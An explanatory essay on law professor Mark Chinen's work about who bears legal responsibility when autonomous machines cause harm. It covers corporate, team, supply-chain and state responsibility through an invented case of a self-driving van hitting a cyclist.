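# Mark Chinen on collective and organizational responsibility for autonomous AI systems

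## Who answers when people, firms and machines cause harm together

Mark Chinen is a law professor who writes about legal responsibility for autonomous machines, meaning machines and software that act to some degree without direction from their makers or users. Examples include self-driving cars and weapons that select their own targets. When such a machine hurts someone, many people have usually had a part in it, including engineers at several firms, their managers, an owner, and perhaps a government. Chinen asks which of them, if any, should answer for the harm, and on what ground, when none of them did anything plainly wrong.

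Chinen has taught at Seattle University School of Law since 1996. Before that, he spent seven years at the Washington firm Covington & Burling, where his practice included corporate law, securities and international trade. In 2014 he published an article on state responsibility, the rules on when a country must answer for a wrong. He turned to machines in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016), then wrote two books, *Law and Autonomous Machines* (2019) and *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

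The 2016 article centers on what Chinen calls associational responsibility, which means holding someone responsible for harm that another person, a group or a machine mainly caused. He thinks lawyers and moral philosophers are both uneasy about it, and that autonomous machines will make it hard to avoid.

In an invented case, firm A assembles a self-driving delivery van with driving software from firm B and sensors from firm C. The van fails to brake for a cyclist, whose injuries cost $9 million in care and lost earnings. Investigators find that C's sensors met their specification, that B had tested its software properly, that A had put the parts together correctly, and that no individual at any of the firms was careless. The failure came from how the sensors and software worked together. At dusk the sensors returned a weak signal, and the software, which had been adjusting itself to that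 route for months, classified the signal as a drifting plastic bag.

### Large systems and many hands

Chinen tests the law against a demand that Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology and ethics, made in 2014. Asaro called for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that apply to "systems of humans and machines working together", so that large organizations of people and machines can produce good results, answer for bad ones and improve. Asaro was addressing ethicists, but Chinen puts the same demand to lawyers and remarks on how practical it is. Asaro assumes the machines are coming and wants rules that will make the combination work. These rules would have to judge a large organization or a long supply chain rather than one person with a tool, and the words "working together" suggest that the machine is more like a colleague than a tool.

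Blame is hard to place in large organizations even without machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers were to assign responsibility by position in the hierarchy or to blame the collective. Thompson rejected both because he thought they distorted the notion of responsibility, and he preferred to keep looking for the individuals responsible.

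In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which deals with complex organizations generally, Thompson holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects an official's excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because everyone else in the office could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Even on this strict account, investigators of an oil spill or a financial crisis can find every person who erred, give each a fair share of blame, and still be left with a harm much larger than all the faults combined.

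Chinen's 2016 article describes this problem without using the phrase "many hands". He draws on a passage about engineering in *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book on how to build machines that behave ethically. They write that hundreds of engineers contribute to the design of a machine, with different companies, research centers and design teams working on separate pieces of hardware and software. Because the design is modular, it can happen that "no single person or group can fully grasp" how the finished system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs. Chinen uses the passage to question rules that would make designers answerable for whatever they could reasonably foresee.

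The passage also makes Thompson's problem worse. In a government office the contributions are tangled, but an inquiry with enough time and files might lay most of them out. In modular engineering, the knowledge is divided among the firms. C's engineers know what their sensors return at dusk, and B's engineers know roughly how the software sorts signals, but nobody knew what the two would do together on that street after months of adjustment. This ignorance is real, and the firms could not have built the van without dividing the knowledge this way.

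Thompson would press the engineers harder than that. He says it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if the executive did not foresee the particular one. B's managers surely know that their software will misread some objects in poor light. Still, his standard is aimed at people who failed to take reasonable precautions against a known kind of error, and in the van case everybody took them. His method is much less useful when there are no culprits than when an organization has hidden them.

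### Why blame weakens as autonomy grows

In Chinen's view, how well existing law works depends on the nexus between the machine and human activity and on how autonomously the machine makes decisions. The nexus is how closely the machine's behavior can be connected with what some person or group wanted done.

If a man damages his neighbor's bushes with pruning shears, he is clearly responsible. A self-driving car is a harder case, but Chinen thinks it is not so different from a chauffeur. While the car is driving its owner, a court could treat the owner as the principal and apply agency law, the rules on when one party is responsible for another who acts on its behalf. Even when a machine is completely autonomous, responsibility is fairly clear if people plainly directed it to some end. For example, an officer who instructs an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is liable for that crime.

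The link between a firm and the harm its machine causes weakens when the machine acts outside its assigned task. Lawyers speak of a "frolic and detour" when an employee leaves the job for purposes of his own, and the employer is then no longer liable for what he does. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) gives the example of a driver who takes the delivery truck to visit a friend. Chinen thinks a completely autonomous machine could go on a frolic too, but unlike the driver, the machine can't be sued by the person it harms.

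Asaro attributes the problem to a combination of two facts. Autonomous machines are unpredictable, and they have causal agency without legal agency, meaning that they can cause things to happen but a court cannot find them liable. He points out that parents may have to answer for small children, but usually not for grown ones, who have become legal agents themselves. An autonomous machine acts on its own, as a grown child does, but it is not a legal agent.

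Nearly all the philosophers Chinen surveys, from Aristotle onward, think it fair to blame a person who knew what he was doing and did it freely, and Chinen finds this moral view behind the legal rules. He quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who adds that it is unfair to impose sanctions on people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Makers and users give up knowledge and control as a machine decides more for itself. The law also becomes less able to encourage care, since people cannot take much care over a thing they cannot supervise. The two variables, autonomy and nexus, are therefore less separate than they look, and autonomy undermines responsibility mainly by weakening the nexus.

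### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this result in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary practice of holding people responsible for what they control. An operating manual describes what a device will do, so the user who starts it takes on responsibility for the consequences. If the device doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

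Machines that keep learning after delivery fit neither half of this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and his firm loses a lot of money. No operator ordered this. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent it, because the system had changed its own settings and because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Those errors are part of how it works rather than a flaw in the product. Matthias argues that such cases create a responsibility gap, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

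Matthias says that knowing roughly how often a system will go wrong does not help settle whether its manufacturer is responsible, because a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors. Thompson takes nearly the opposite position on executives, for whom knowing the kind of mistake is enough. The disagreement matters because a firm that sells ten thousand vans can be almost certain that some of them will injure people, yet be unable to say which ones or when. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. But he treats this as a separate point, since the fault would lie in how the firm sold the product, and still no one would be responsible for the missed meeting itself.

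In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Chinen's article mentions, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft understands the situation and acts deliberately, for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and argues that none of them can satisfactorily be held responsible. In his view, to the extent that an agent is autonomous, its actions come from its own ends and nobody else can be responsible for them. Because he holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

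Sparrow's principle is too strong as an account of law. Employers routinely pay for harm that their employees do on the job, and employees are as autonomous as any agent we know of. Matthias makes a weaker assumption, that the machine keeps learning in ways neither its maker nor its operator can follow. That assumption fits the van better, since nobody supposes the van had goals of its own when it classified a cyclist as a plastic bag.

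Chinen draws on both writers but denies that Sparrow's conclusion applies to law. People may do whatever the law does not prohibit, so building or using a machine can be legal even if courts cannot hold a designer or a commander liable for what it does. Sparrow can treat the gap as a reason not to deploy the weapon, but a lawyer has to expect that it will be deployed anyway and will do some harm for which no one is legally accountable.

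### Groups that count as one person

The obvious reply is that the cyclist would sue a company, never an engineer. Chinen accepts that law deals with groups and always has. Products liability, the law on defective goods, mostly concerns large enterprises. Partnership and corporate law set out the rights and duties of owners and managers. Criminal law covers conspiracy and aiding and abetting, international law is by definition about states, and regulation applies to nearly every large organization.

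Chinen argues that once the question becomes one of liability or punishment, the analysis turns individualistic and treats the group as a single actor facing another single actor. In a products case, the manufacturer is one defendant, whatever happened inside it, and a corporation is one debtor to its creditors. The law of state responsibility, which Chinen wrote about two years earlier, treats the state as a single unit and disregards its component parts. Conspiracy law does extend liability across a group, but the controversy over it in some legal systems reflects the same individualism, since the objection is that it pays too little attention to each person's own guilt.

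Treating a firm as a person is a useful fiction that gives the cyclist someone to sue, but it works by ignoring what happens inside the firm. It does not explain why A should pay the $9 million rather than B or C, when all three did their parts properly. It also doesn't settle who within A should bear the cost, although any money a company pays would otherwise have gone to somebody. Chinen asks whether an approach designed around the individual can meet Asaro's demand at all when it has to judge several firms and a machine that made the last decision itself.

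Chinen fears that the law will reach an impasse between two undesirable outcomes. Suing the machine is no use, because it has neither a "soul to be damned" nor a "body to be kicked", an old complaint about corporations that applies even more to machines. If courts excuse the humans because none of them was at fault, the costs of accidents shift to consumers and civilians, and designers and manufacturers lose a reason to avoid unreasonable risks. Chinen calls this outcome impunity. If courts instead hold people responsible who are less culpable than the machine, they impose responsibility by association. Scholars of group responsibility have tried to justify this, but he thinks they have not quite succeeded. Impunity would leave the cyclist with the $9 million loss, while responsibility by association would move it to people at A, B or C who were no more careless than the cyclist was.

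## The case for holding firms, teams and supply chains responsible

Anyone who wants A, B or C to pay for the cyclist's injuries must explain why a company that did its job properly should be responsible for the result. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons, and Chinen discusses most of them in his 2016 article. These writers disagree about whether the responsible party is a single company, a team, the whole supply chain, each engineer who could foresee the harm, or the people and the machine taken together.

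### Companies as agents

Some philosophers think a company can itself be responsible, beyond anything its employees did. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) gives three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must face significant choices, be able to recognize the relative value of the options, and be able to choose based on those values. Pettit thinks businesses, universities and churches routinely meet all three. He also thinks it is worth holding the company responsible even when some members are answerable for their own parts, because members may have excuses that the company lacks.

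An invented variation on the van case shows how that can happen. Suppose A's policy is to sell the van only if the sensors are good enough, the software is good enough, and the joint testing was long enough. Three managers vote on each condition separately. The first doubts the sensors, the second the software and the third the testing, so every condition passes by two votes to one and A sells the van. Yet each manager believed that one condition had failed and, deciding alone, would not have sold the van. Each can offer that as an excuse, but A can't, because its own procedure produced the decision. A skeptic would look for whoever designed the procedure, but may not find anyone to hold responsible if it developed over many years.

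David Copp argues that a group can sometimes be morally responsible for an outcome even though its members are not. Kirk Ludwig (2007), in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, describes Copp as reasoning that if our moral judgments about groups are correct, collective agents must exist. Ludwig and Seumas Miller disputed the argument, and Copp was still answering them in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). David Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends Copp's position but reads it as a fairly weak claim that leaves common ideas about individual responsibility in place. On that reading, blaming a firm would not automatically excuse a careless engineer who works there.

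In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List argues that treating organized groups as responsible agents may avoid responsibility gaps in some cases where a group causes harm that the individuals' responsibility does not fully cover.

Chinen reports that John Hasnas rejects this view for corporations, arguing that a corporation is a legal fiction and so cannot bear moral responsibility. Others on his side would return the law's focus to individuals. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* starts from the premise that the law generally holds responsible only those who exercise free will, and proposes individual liability for corporate crime. *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law* also calls for more attention to culpable individuals, but accepts that a civil suit against a company can help bring about change. In the van case, no individual is culpable, so a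 civil suit would help the cyclist more, since a court could order A to pay without deciding whether A deserves blame.

Chinen thinks the law has in a sense answered its own version of the question, because corporations and states already have legal duties. Holding a state responsible for its robot weapon would be a small step, since the state owns the weapon. But he notes that several ethicists accept this kind of responsibility only for lasting groups with centralized decision-making, such as an army or a corporation, and not for the crowd at a sporting event. Companies A, B and C each qualify, but the three together do not, because no board decides for all of them. Each company can then say, as its engineers did, that it did its own part properly, and the problem of many hands recurs with firms in place of officials.

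### Corporate crime without a guilty employee

The criminal law scholar Thomas Weigend has considered whether a corporation could commit a crime through a machine. According to *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), the introduction to the book containing his chapter, he begins with the dispute over punishing corporations for their employees' crimes. He then argues that the reasons for attributing an employee's conduct to a corporation could also apply to a robot's conduct. But he would limit criminal liability to cases where people acting for the corporation were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot.

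That limit protects blameless companies, and it means that nobody could convict A, B or C over the cyclist. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) makes an objection to American law that could also be made to this limit. American prosecutors must first find an employee whose crime can count as the company's. The article argues that this rule misses cases in which people would ordinarily blame the organization rather than any individual. It adds that the rule gets worse at reaching cases as the grounds for blaming the organization get stronger, and that machine learning will widen this mismatch. Weigend requires only negligence, not an employee's crime, but he too needs a human failing before the company can be guilty.

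The objection is persuasive when a company's procedures let errors through without any one person being at fault, as A's voting procedure did. It is weaker in the original van case, where investigators found nothing wrong with the firms' work. Dropping Weigend's limit there would mean convicting a company just for selling a machine that learns. The 2024 chapter advises against punishing people for that alone, and prefers civil compensation and strict licensing of self-learning robots.

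### Teams

Ian Lee proposes a looser model than the corporate person. In the passages that Chinen quotes, Lee says collectivities are "not quasi-persons, but teams", and that a team exists when its members regard themselves as a team and act on principles that are rational for the group. A member can then be responsible for a teammate's actions without taking part in them, because contributing to the team's goals makes the member culpable to some degree.

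Lee would condemn the team as well as its members. If a firm's engineers routinely signed off tests late on Fridays, punishing only the one who signed off the faulty test would not address the habit. Condemning the team draws attention to the norms that contributed to the wrong and to each member's responsibility for those norms.

This could help with the van because a team need not be a single company. Chinen says the idea would make it possible to hold looser associations responsible, such as a manufacturer with its programmers and engineers. But he thinks it only shifts the question of which groups count to whether a collective has enough shared norms to be a team, which people will always be able to dispute. Some would say that the contracts defining each firm's rights and duties are sufficient, while others would say that such norms are "too thin" to create the common ethos and goals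 of a sports team.

The second group has the better case on Lee's own definition. B's engineers may sell the same software to several rival carmakers and never meet anyone from A. They are unlikely to see themselves as teammates of A, let alone of the people who made the sensors. There is also a perverse incentive, because a firm worried about liability could keep its suppliers at a distance and discourage the cooperation that might have caught the fault.

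One reply is to drop the requirement that members see themselves as a team. *Moral Entanglement in Group Decision-Making* (2024) argues that a person who joins an organized group such as a company becomes entangled in the decisions of its other members, whether or not the person intends this. On this view, an engineer at B could not disown B's decisions by saying they don't see themselves as part of a team. But the van's failure arose between B and C, and the argument does much less to connect those two because nobody at B joined C.

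### A common enterprise

A court can make the companies in a supply chain pay damages even if they are not a team. In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck (2014) starts from the injured person and works back to the companies. He thinks ordinary products liability can deal with crashes caused by human mistakes in design, manufacture or warnings, and he focuses on the rare crash that no one can trace to a defect.

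Chinen adapts a 1957 Louisiana case in which a car struck a Mrs. Arnold as she hurried across a street. In his version, the car has no driver, and its engineers have programmed it to steer into a brick wall if necessary to avoid hitting her. Instead it brakes gently, which spares its passenger and the car behind but injures Mrs. Arnold. All its mechanical parts worked. To win under the usual cost-benefit test, she would probably have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident, and jurors might even find the gentle braking sensible.

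For such cases Vladeck proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault". He expects driverless cars to be much safer than the cars they replace, so he does not claim that they are especially dangerous. His first reason is that people injured through no fault of their own should receive compensation. The companies can also absorb the cost or spread it through prices. If one van in ten thousand causes a $9 million injury, that is $900 a van. Strict liability would also save the expense of litigating faults that no expert can find, and he thinks a predictable rule is better for innovation than an uncertain one. He describes the result as a form of court-compelled insurance.

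Vladeck asks which company should provide the insurance. Under existing law the manufacturer is the usual defendant, and it can try to recover money from its suppliers. He thinks this right to recover may be an "empty gesture", because the manufacturer would have to show that a component was defective, which nobody can do in these cases. He also thinks it is a mistake to shield the suppliers from liability, because they make the most complex parts and should have a reason to keep improving them.

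Vladeck's solution adapts common enterprise liability, a doctrine courts have used against groups of related companies that defraud consumers. Courts look for signs such as common control, shared offices and mixed funds. Each company in the group is then jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them. Vladeck admits that his version departs substantially from the doctrine. It would cover companies that worked toward the common end of building the car, even if they did not operate jointly and none of them was a wrongdoer.

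In the van case, the cyclist collects $9 million from A, and A then seeks contributions from B and C. Vladeck gives no formula for the shares, so the table compares some possible divisions. The division by value assumes that A accounts for 60% of the van's price, B for 30% and C for 10%.

| How the $9 million is divided | A finally pays | B finally pays | C finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, with no provable defect | $9 million | $0 | $0 |
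| Equal shares | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Shares by value | $5.4 million | $2.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Equal shares, but C is bankrupt and A and B split its share | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $0 |

The cyclist receives $9 million in every row and does not have to find out which company erred or wait while the three companies argue about percentages. A and B, rather than the cyclist, also bear the risk that C cannot pay.

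Chinen objects that joint liability "extends the reach of associational liability even further". Strict liability already requires no culpability, only some relevant association between the defendant and the harm. Under Vladeck's plan, C is associated with the harm through a project, and may have to pay for a failure in software it never saw. When C goes bankrupt, B's bill rises from $3 million to $4.5 million for reasons unrelated to how B wrote its software.

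It is also hard to say who belongs to such an enterprise. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) includes the physicians and hospitals that use medical AI as well as its manufacturers. In the van example, the enterprise might include the delivery company that bought the van, although Vladeck thinks it unfair to burden an owner who had nothing to do with the accident.

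Chinen's objection is correct as a description, and Vladeck would accept much of it, since he says that there would be no wrongdoers. Vladeck's reasons are about who can best bear a loss. They are good reasons for making B pay, but they don't show that B is responsible for what happened in any sense that would justify blame.

### Responsibility that does not divide

In 2010, a working group of scholars produced five rules on moral responsibility for computing artifacts. Rule 2 tries to establish the responsibility of each person involved. As Chinen quotes it, shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", and a person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. If three hundred engineers worked on the van, each engineer's responsibility is not reduced to one three-hundredth. Under this rule, an engineer who notices a fault cannot treat it as mostly someone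 else's problem, which is sensible guidance for people who work in large groups.

The rule holds people responsible for an artifact's effects only to the degree that they could reasonably foresee them. Chinen thinks modular engineering undermines this part of the rule.

How many people the rule makes answerable depends on how specifically one describes the accident. No one is answerable if people must have been able to foresee this particular mistake, but if it is enough that they could foresee mistakes of that kind, as Thompson holds for executives, much of B's staff is answerable, and no one's responsibility is reduced because others share it. Chinen observes in a footnote that, because so many things are foreseeable, calling a risk foreseeable is a judgment about who should bear it.

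A defender of the rule could point out that A's engineers joined the parts and could foresee that components which work separately may fail together. That seems right, and it is a good reason to make someone at A test the combination. But A assembled the parts correctly. Rule 2 works best when a person could have found the problem by looking harder, and the van case is difficult because even that might have found nothing.

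### People and machines as one subject

Chinen describes F. Allan Hanson's argument that moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out, which need not be a single human being. Someone driving a car is in a sense a different subject from the same person riding a bicycle. If an action is possible only through several human and nonhuman participants, Hanson says, the agent must consist of all of them, which he calls an extended agency.

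Hanson accepts that the humans in an extended agency must be free and aware of the consequences before anyone holds them responsible. But he argues that responsibility also requires an action, and people often cannot act without the other parts of the agency. Since there would be nothing to be responsible for without the whole agency, he concludes that responsibility belongs to the whole. He thinks this explains why a person's responsibilities grow when they move from a bicycle to a car, and grow again if they become president of the United States and have the nuclear codes.

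Chinen has some sympathy for this. He can imagine people becoming so used to living with machines that they no longer feel it unfair to answer for harm they did not intend. But he distinguishes being responsible, which means having helped cause the harm, from being held responsible, which brings sanctions. A person and a machine may have caused an accident together, but only the person will feel the penalty, perhaps for something they could not foresee or control.

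Chinen's other objection concerns membership. People enter and leave extended agencies all day as they use cars and computers. Some of these agencies last for years, but others are very brief and can still do serious harm. If the agency no longer exists when the victim sues, Chinen expects people to look for a responsible human instead. Membership is even harder to determine for the van, because it may have had nobody in it, whereas Hanson's car has a driver. The van's human part might have been a dispatcher, the engineers at B, or a customer waiting for a parcel.

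Chinen expects beliefs about individual responsibility to change only at the margins, but some evidence suggests that ordinary people are more flexible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites work by Noh which found that laypeople distribute responsibility across networks of humans and AI. This finding supports Hanson on how people assign responsibility, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a penalty for being part of such a network.

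*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a lasting legal form for short-lived software agents, which can appear in large numbers for a single task and then vanish. It would put them under a legal entity called an A-corp. One A-corp could cover a single running copy of a model or a coalition of different models, and it would survive after all its original members had gone. A victim could identify the A-corp and trace it to a responsible human, who would have an incentive to oversee the agents. If this worked, it would largely answer Chinen's objection about short-lived agencies. His objection about sanctions would remain, because the proposal relies on finding a human to bear them.

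## Chinen's doubts about passing a group's responsibility to its members

Suppose a court finds that A, B and C are responsible for the van crash as a group. The group has no money of its own, so the $9 million must come from one or more of the three firms, and in the end from their shareholders, employees or customers. Philosophers call it distribution when a group's responsibility, or its cost, passes to the members.

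Chinen starts from the philosopher Virginia Held's 1970 point that a judgment that a group is morally responsible does not logically imply any judgment about its members. An orchestra can perform badly even though the oboist played every note correctly. Most writers on the subject therefore think that a group's responsibility can pass to a member only if that member is culpable to some degree. They have looked for that culpability mainly in the goals and benefits that members share.

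### Shared goals

If five people plan a robbery, they share a criminal purpose, and it seems fair to hold each of them responsible when the robbery happens. A, B and C also share a purpose, but theirs is to build a self-driving van, which Chinen regards as desirable. He asks why sharing that goal should make them responsible for harm they did not set out to cause.

One answer is that under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, it need not matter whether a goal was good or bad. It is enough that people could foresee that their activity might cause harm. Chinen replies that this is no longer an argument from shared goals. If B is responsible because the harm was foreseeable, B would be responsible whether or not B shared any goal with A.

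People can also share an end and disagree about the means. Soldiers may all want to take the same bridge, but if one of them commits a war crime on the way, the law does not impute the crime to the others. In the van case, B might have wanted to launch in spring as much as A did and still have asked for two more months of testing at dusk. Under a rule based only on goals, B would get no credit for asking. Chinen concludes that sharing a goal is not enough by itself, and that we have to go back to separating legitimate ends and means from illegitimate ones.

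This seems right about goals alone, but he moves quickly past a better version of the argument. The firms' goal was to put thousands of vans on public roads, and they knew that some would injure people. A desirable goal can still impose a risk on strangers, and those who chose it together are more closely connected to the resulting injuries than a passer-by is. That is a reason to look to them before the cyclist, though it doesn't make them culpable.

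### Shared benefits

Profit looks like a firmer basis, since it seems fair that all three firms share the costs of a van they made money from. Chinen notes that the same reasoning supports agency law, because an employer and an employee both gain from their relationship, and that it would also apply to the owner or passenger of a self-driving car, who uses it for their own benefit.

The philosopher Mark Reiff objects that members of a group do not benefit equally. A court would need to measure each member's benefit, and Chinen doubts that this is always possible, partly because benefits cross the boundaries of groups. For example, customers get cheaper parcels from the van, and if such vans are safer than human drivers, even cyclists benefit from them.

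The political theorist Richard Vernon adds that the cost of a sanction may be out of proportion to the benefit. If C earns $20 on each set of sensors and has sold ten thousand sets, its total profit is $200,000. An equal share of the liability for the cyclist's injuries would cost C $3 million, fifteen times that profit.

Reiff also objects that benefiting from a wrong is a different wrong from the original one. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle may have to give it back, but that doesn't make them a thief. On this reasoning, C might owe its $200,000, but the argument from benefit would not justify charging it the other $2.8 million.

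Chinen calls it sensible, and "not unfair", to hold people liable because they share a group's goals and benefits. He concludes only that no single justification is completely satisfactory. But he tests each justification separately. A chose the project, profited most from it and could foresee that some vans would hit people. Each of these facts is a weak reason for making A pay, but together they are a fairly strong one. The same considerations, taken together, give a much weaker reason for making C pay.

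Chinen also borrows a practical worry from Reiff. If people are liable for what others in their group do, they can't escape punishment by behaving well, so they may as well join in and take the benefits. Chinen thinks this liability would also give people less reason to stop others from doing harm. That seems wrong wherever prevention would work. If B must pay $3 million every time a van hits someone, B has a $3 million reason to prevent it. The worry is sound only for members who will pay the same amount whatever they do, such as an ordinary citizen or a small shareholder.

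### Punishment, liability and three ways to split a bill

Avia Pasternak, a political philosopher, tries to reduce the problem by separating punishment from liability. Chinen relies on her chapter *The Distributive Effect of Collective Punishment* (2012). For Pasternak, punishment expresses anger and moral judgment, so it should not fall on members who are not personally culpable. Liability does not condemn anyone. It is meant to cover the costs of a breach of law and compensate the victims, so she thinks members can fairly share it. A court could then make C pay without suggesting that C did anything wrong.

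Chinen answers in a footnote that the two problems are analytically the same. People normally think that anyone who bears the legal consequences of another's act must be culpable to some extent, whether or not those consequences are criminal. The cyclist's injury is a reason for somebody to pay, but it doesn't explain why a party that didn't cause the injury should pay.

Chinen underrates the distinction between sharing a burden and being guilty. People pay taxes that help flood victims, and few of them feel accused of causing the flood. They want to know whether the burden is fairly divided.

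Pasternak describes three ways to divide a group's responsibility among its members: they can pay in proportion to their involvement, they can pay equal shares, or a few chosen at random can pay everything. Suppose investigators attribute 60% of the van's failure to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. Proportional shares would then match the earlier division by value, with C paying $0.9 million. Under equal shares, C would pay $2.1 million more than its contribution warrants and A would pay $2.4 million less. If one firm were chosen at random with equal odds, it would pay the whole $9 million. Each firm's expected cost would be $3 million, as under equal shares, but C could go bankrupt over a failure to which it contributed 10%.

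She considers proportional shares the most defensible but the hardest to implement, because each member's involvement is difficult to assess. A random choice is easy to carry out but amounts to scapegoating. She settles on equal shares as the best compromise.

The crash required both a weak signal from C's sensors and a wrong classification by B's software, and the van would have braked if either had been absent. No investigation could discover that one of these necessary conditions contributed 30% and the other 10%, so somebody would have to choose the proportional shares above. Equal shares avoid that problem but depend on the number of firms. If B and C merged, the new firm would owe $4.5 million instead of the $6 million that B and C would have owed together, even if it kept all their engineers and factories.

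Pasternak defends equal shares among citizens by saying that accepting them is part of what citizenship means. Chinen takes this as a sign that equal sharing can be justified only by some idea about membership. Nothing like citizenship connects C to B. The nearest equivalent would be a contract in which the firms agreed on their shares before the first van went out.

### Why no line runs from the group to the member

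In *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility* (2014), published two years before his article on machines, Chinen gave a deeper explanation of why these justifications fall short. The paper examines what happens to citizens when their country breaks international law and has to pay. The government either taxes them more or spends less on them. For example, a United Nations commission awarded $52 billion for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the money came from sales of Iraqi oil. The 2001 draft articles on state responsibility do not expressly require tribunals to consider how an award will affect the people of the country that pays it.

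Chinen uses Paraguay to illustrate the conflict. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Paraguay had violated the right of members of the Xákmok Kásek indigenous community to a decent life by failing to provide them with water, food, health care and education. It also found the state responsible for the deaths of 13 people who had gone without medical care. In 2012 an arbitration tribunal acting under a treaty with Switzerland ordered Paraguay to pay a private investor $39 million, plus interest and half the costs of the case. Paraguay did not plead a lack of money in either case, and Chinen accepts that not every dollar it saved would have gone to human rights. Still, paying an investor could easily leave a poorer state unable to pay for clinics, and the patients would have had no part in the dispute.

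The usual grounds for passing a group's responsibility to its members are weaker for citizens of a state than for members of a firm. Most people are born into their citizenship and cannot realistically emigrate, so they never chose the state's goals or its benefits. The political theorist Anna Stilz argues that citizens of a democracy can be responsible for what it does because it takes their individual rights into account when it acts. Chinen replies that a rule based on this argument could excuse dictatorships, whose citizens consented to nothing, while holding democracies responsible.

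He then turns to complexity theory, which studies how large numbers of interacting parts can produce patterns that nobody would predict from the parts. In a flock of birds, the standard example, each bird only keeps up with the others and avoids collisions, yet the flock forms a V. On this theory, a state emerges in a similar way from the interactions of individuals, families and groups, together with their language, law and religion. The state is real and has effects of its own, so international law is right to hold it responsible. But Chinen argues that because the state emerges from all those interactions at once, its acts cannot be traced directly to any one citizen. Even if a citizen agreed with an act, her agreement may have no meaningful connection to it. Any rule that passes the state's responsibility on to her is therefore a human construct and somewhat arbitrary.

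Chinen takes his example of harmless-looking work with a terrible result from David Bella's *Emergence and evil* (2006), which draws on an account of the Soviet biological weapons program by its chief research scientist. Bella argues that normal, competent people responding to ordinary working rules and incentives can together produce weapons of mass destruction. Chinen infers that responsibility has to focus on the collective, because the individual contributions can seem unremarkable.

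The scientists are an awkward example for Chinen. However ordinary their working days were, people who develop germs as weapons generally know what the weapons are for, and by Chinen's own account of moral responsibility that knowledge makes them culpable. Bella shows that a terrible outcome does not require wicked people, but that does not make everyone involved blameless. The Soviet taxpayers who unknowingly funded the laboratories and the engineers at B and C would fit Chinen's argument better.

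Chinen's reasoning also has a gap. A relationship is nonlinear when the size of the effect is not proportional to the size of the cause, but the effect can still be traceable to its cause. One skier can start an avalanche that buries a village, and people may still be able to find out who started it. Chinen quotes the complexity theorist Klaus Mainzer, who says that punishment can be proportional to damage only if effects are about as large as their causes. This is a good argument against dividing liability in proportion to each member's contribution, but a weaker one against holding any member responsible at all.

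Chinen acknowledges the theory's limits. Researchers often struggle to say where a complex system ends or what its components are, and it is not always clear how to describe the way it learns and organizes itself. He says it remains to be seen whether the theory describes real social groups or applies to them only by analogy. He also cites writers, including William Frederick on business corporations, who think individuals inside such systems keep enough freedom in the short term to be responsible for what they do.

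The 2014 article makes this argument only about states, and the 2016 article does not repeat it. Part of the argument fits the van case well, because that failure also emerged from an interaction. But the objection that members never chose to belong is much weaker here than it is for citizens, because an engineer can resign, a shareholder can sell their shares, and C could have refused the contract.

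### Second-best remedies

Chinen thinks the gap cannot be closed, so he proposes small repairs to reduce it, all of which he calls second-best. A tribunal could assess how an award would affect human rights in the state that has to pay it. It would weigh this against the seriousness of the wrong and the harm to the injured side, and consider whether a less damaging remedy was available. There is some precedent for this in a case against the Czech Republic, where Ian Brownlie argued in a separate opinion that the country could not have accepted the risk of "national economic disaster" when it signed an investment treaty. The tribunal nevertheless ordered it to pay $267 million.

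Pasternak answers such concerns by pointing out that states imprison serious criminals even though their innocent families suffer. Chinen replies that a prison sentence does not usually violate the family's rights, whereas an award that empties a health budget may make the state breach its legal duties to its own citizens.

The cost could also fall where it does least damage, for instance if the state kept its remaining health spending for those who need it most. But an international tribunal would then be supervising budget decisions that governments normally make. A general law of responsibility covering states, organizations and individuals would deal with every such conflict at once, but at a level even further from ordinary citizens. Citizens' consent would make an award more legitimate, though a majority may have no power to waive a minority's rights. Chinen expects all of these solutions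 to "only half-succeed" and suggests asking in each case whether the benefits of holding the state responsible are worth what its citizens will lose.

### Better machines, and machines as legal persons

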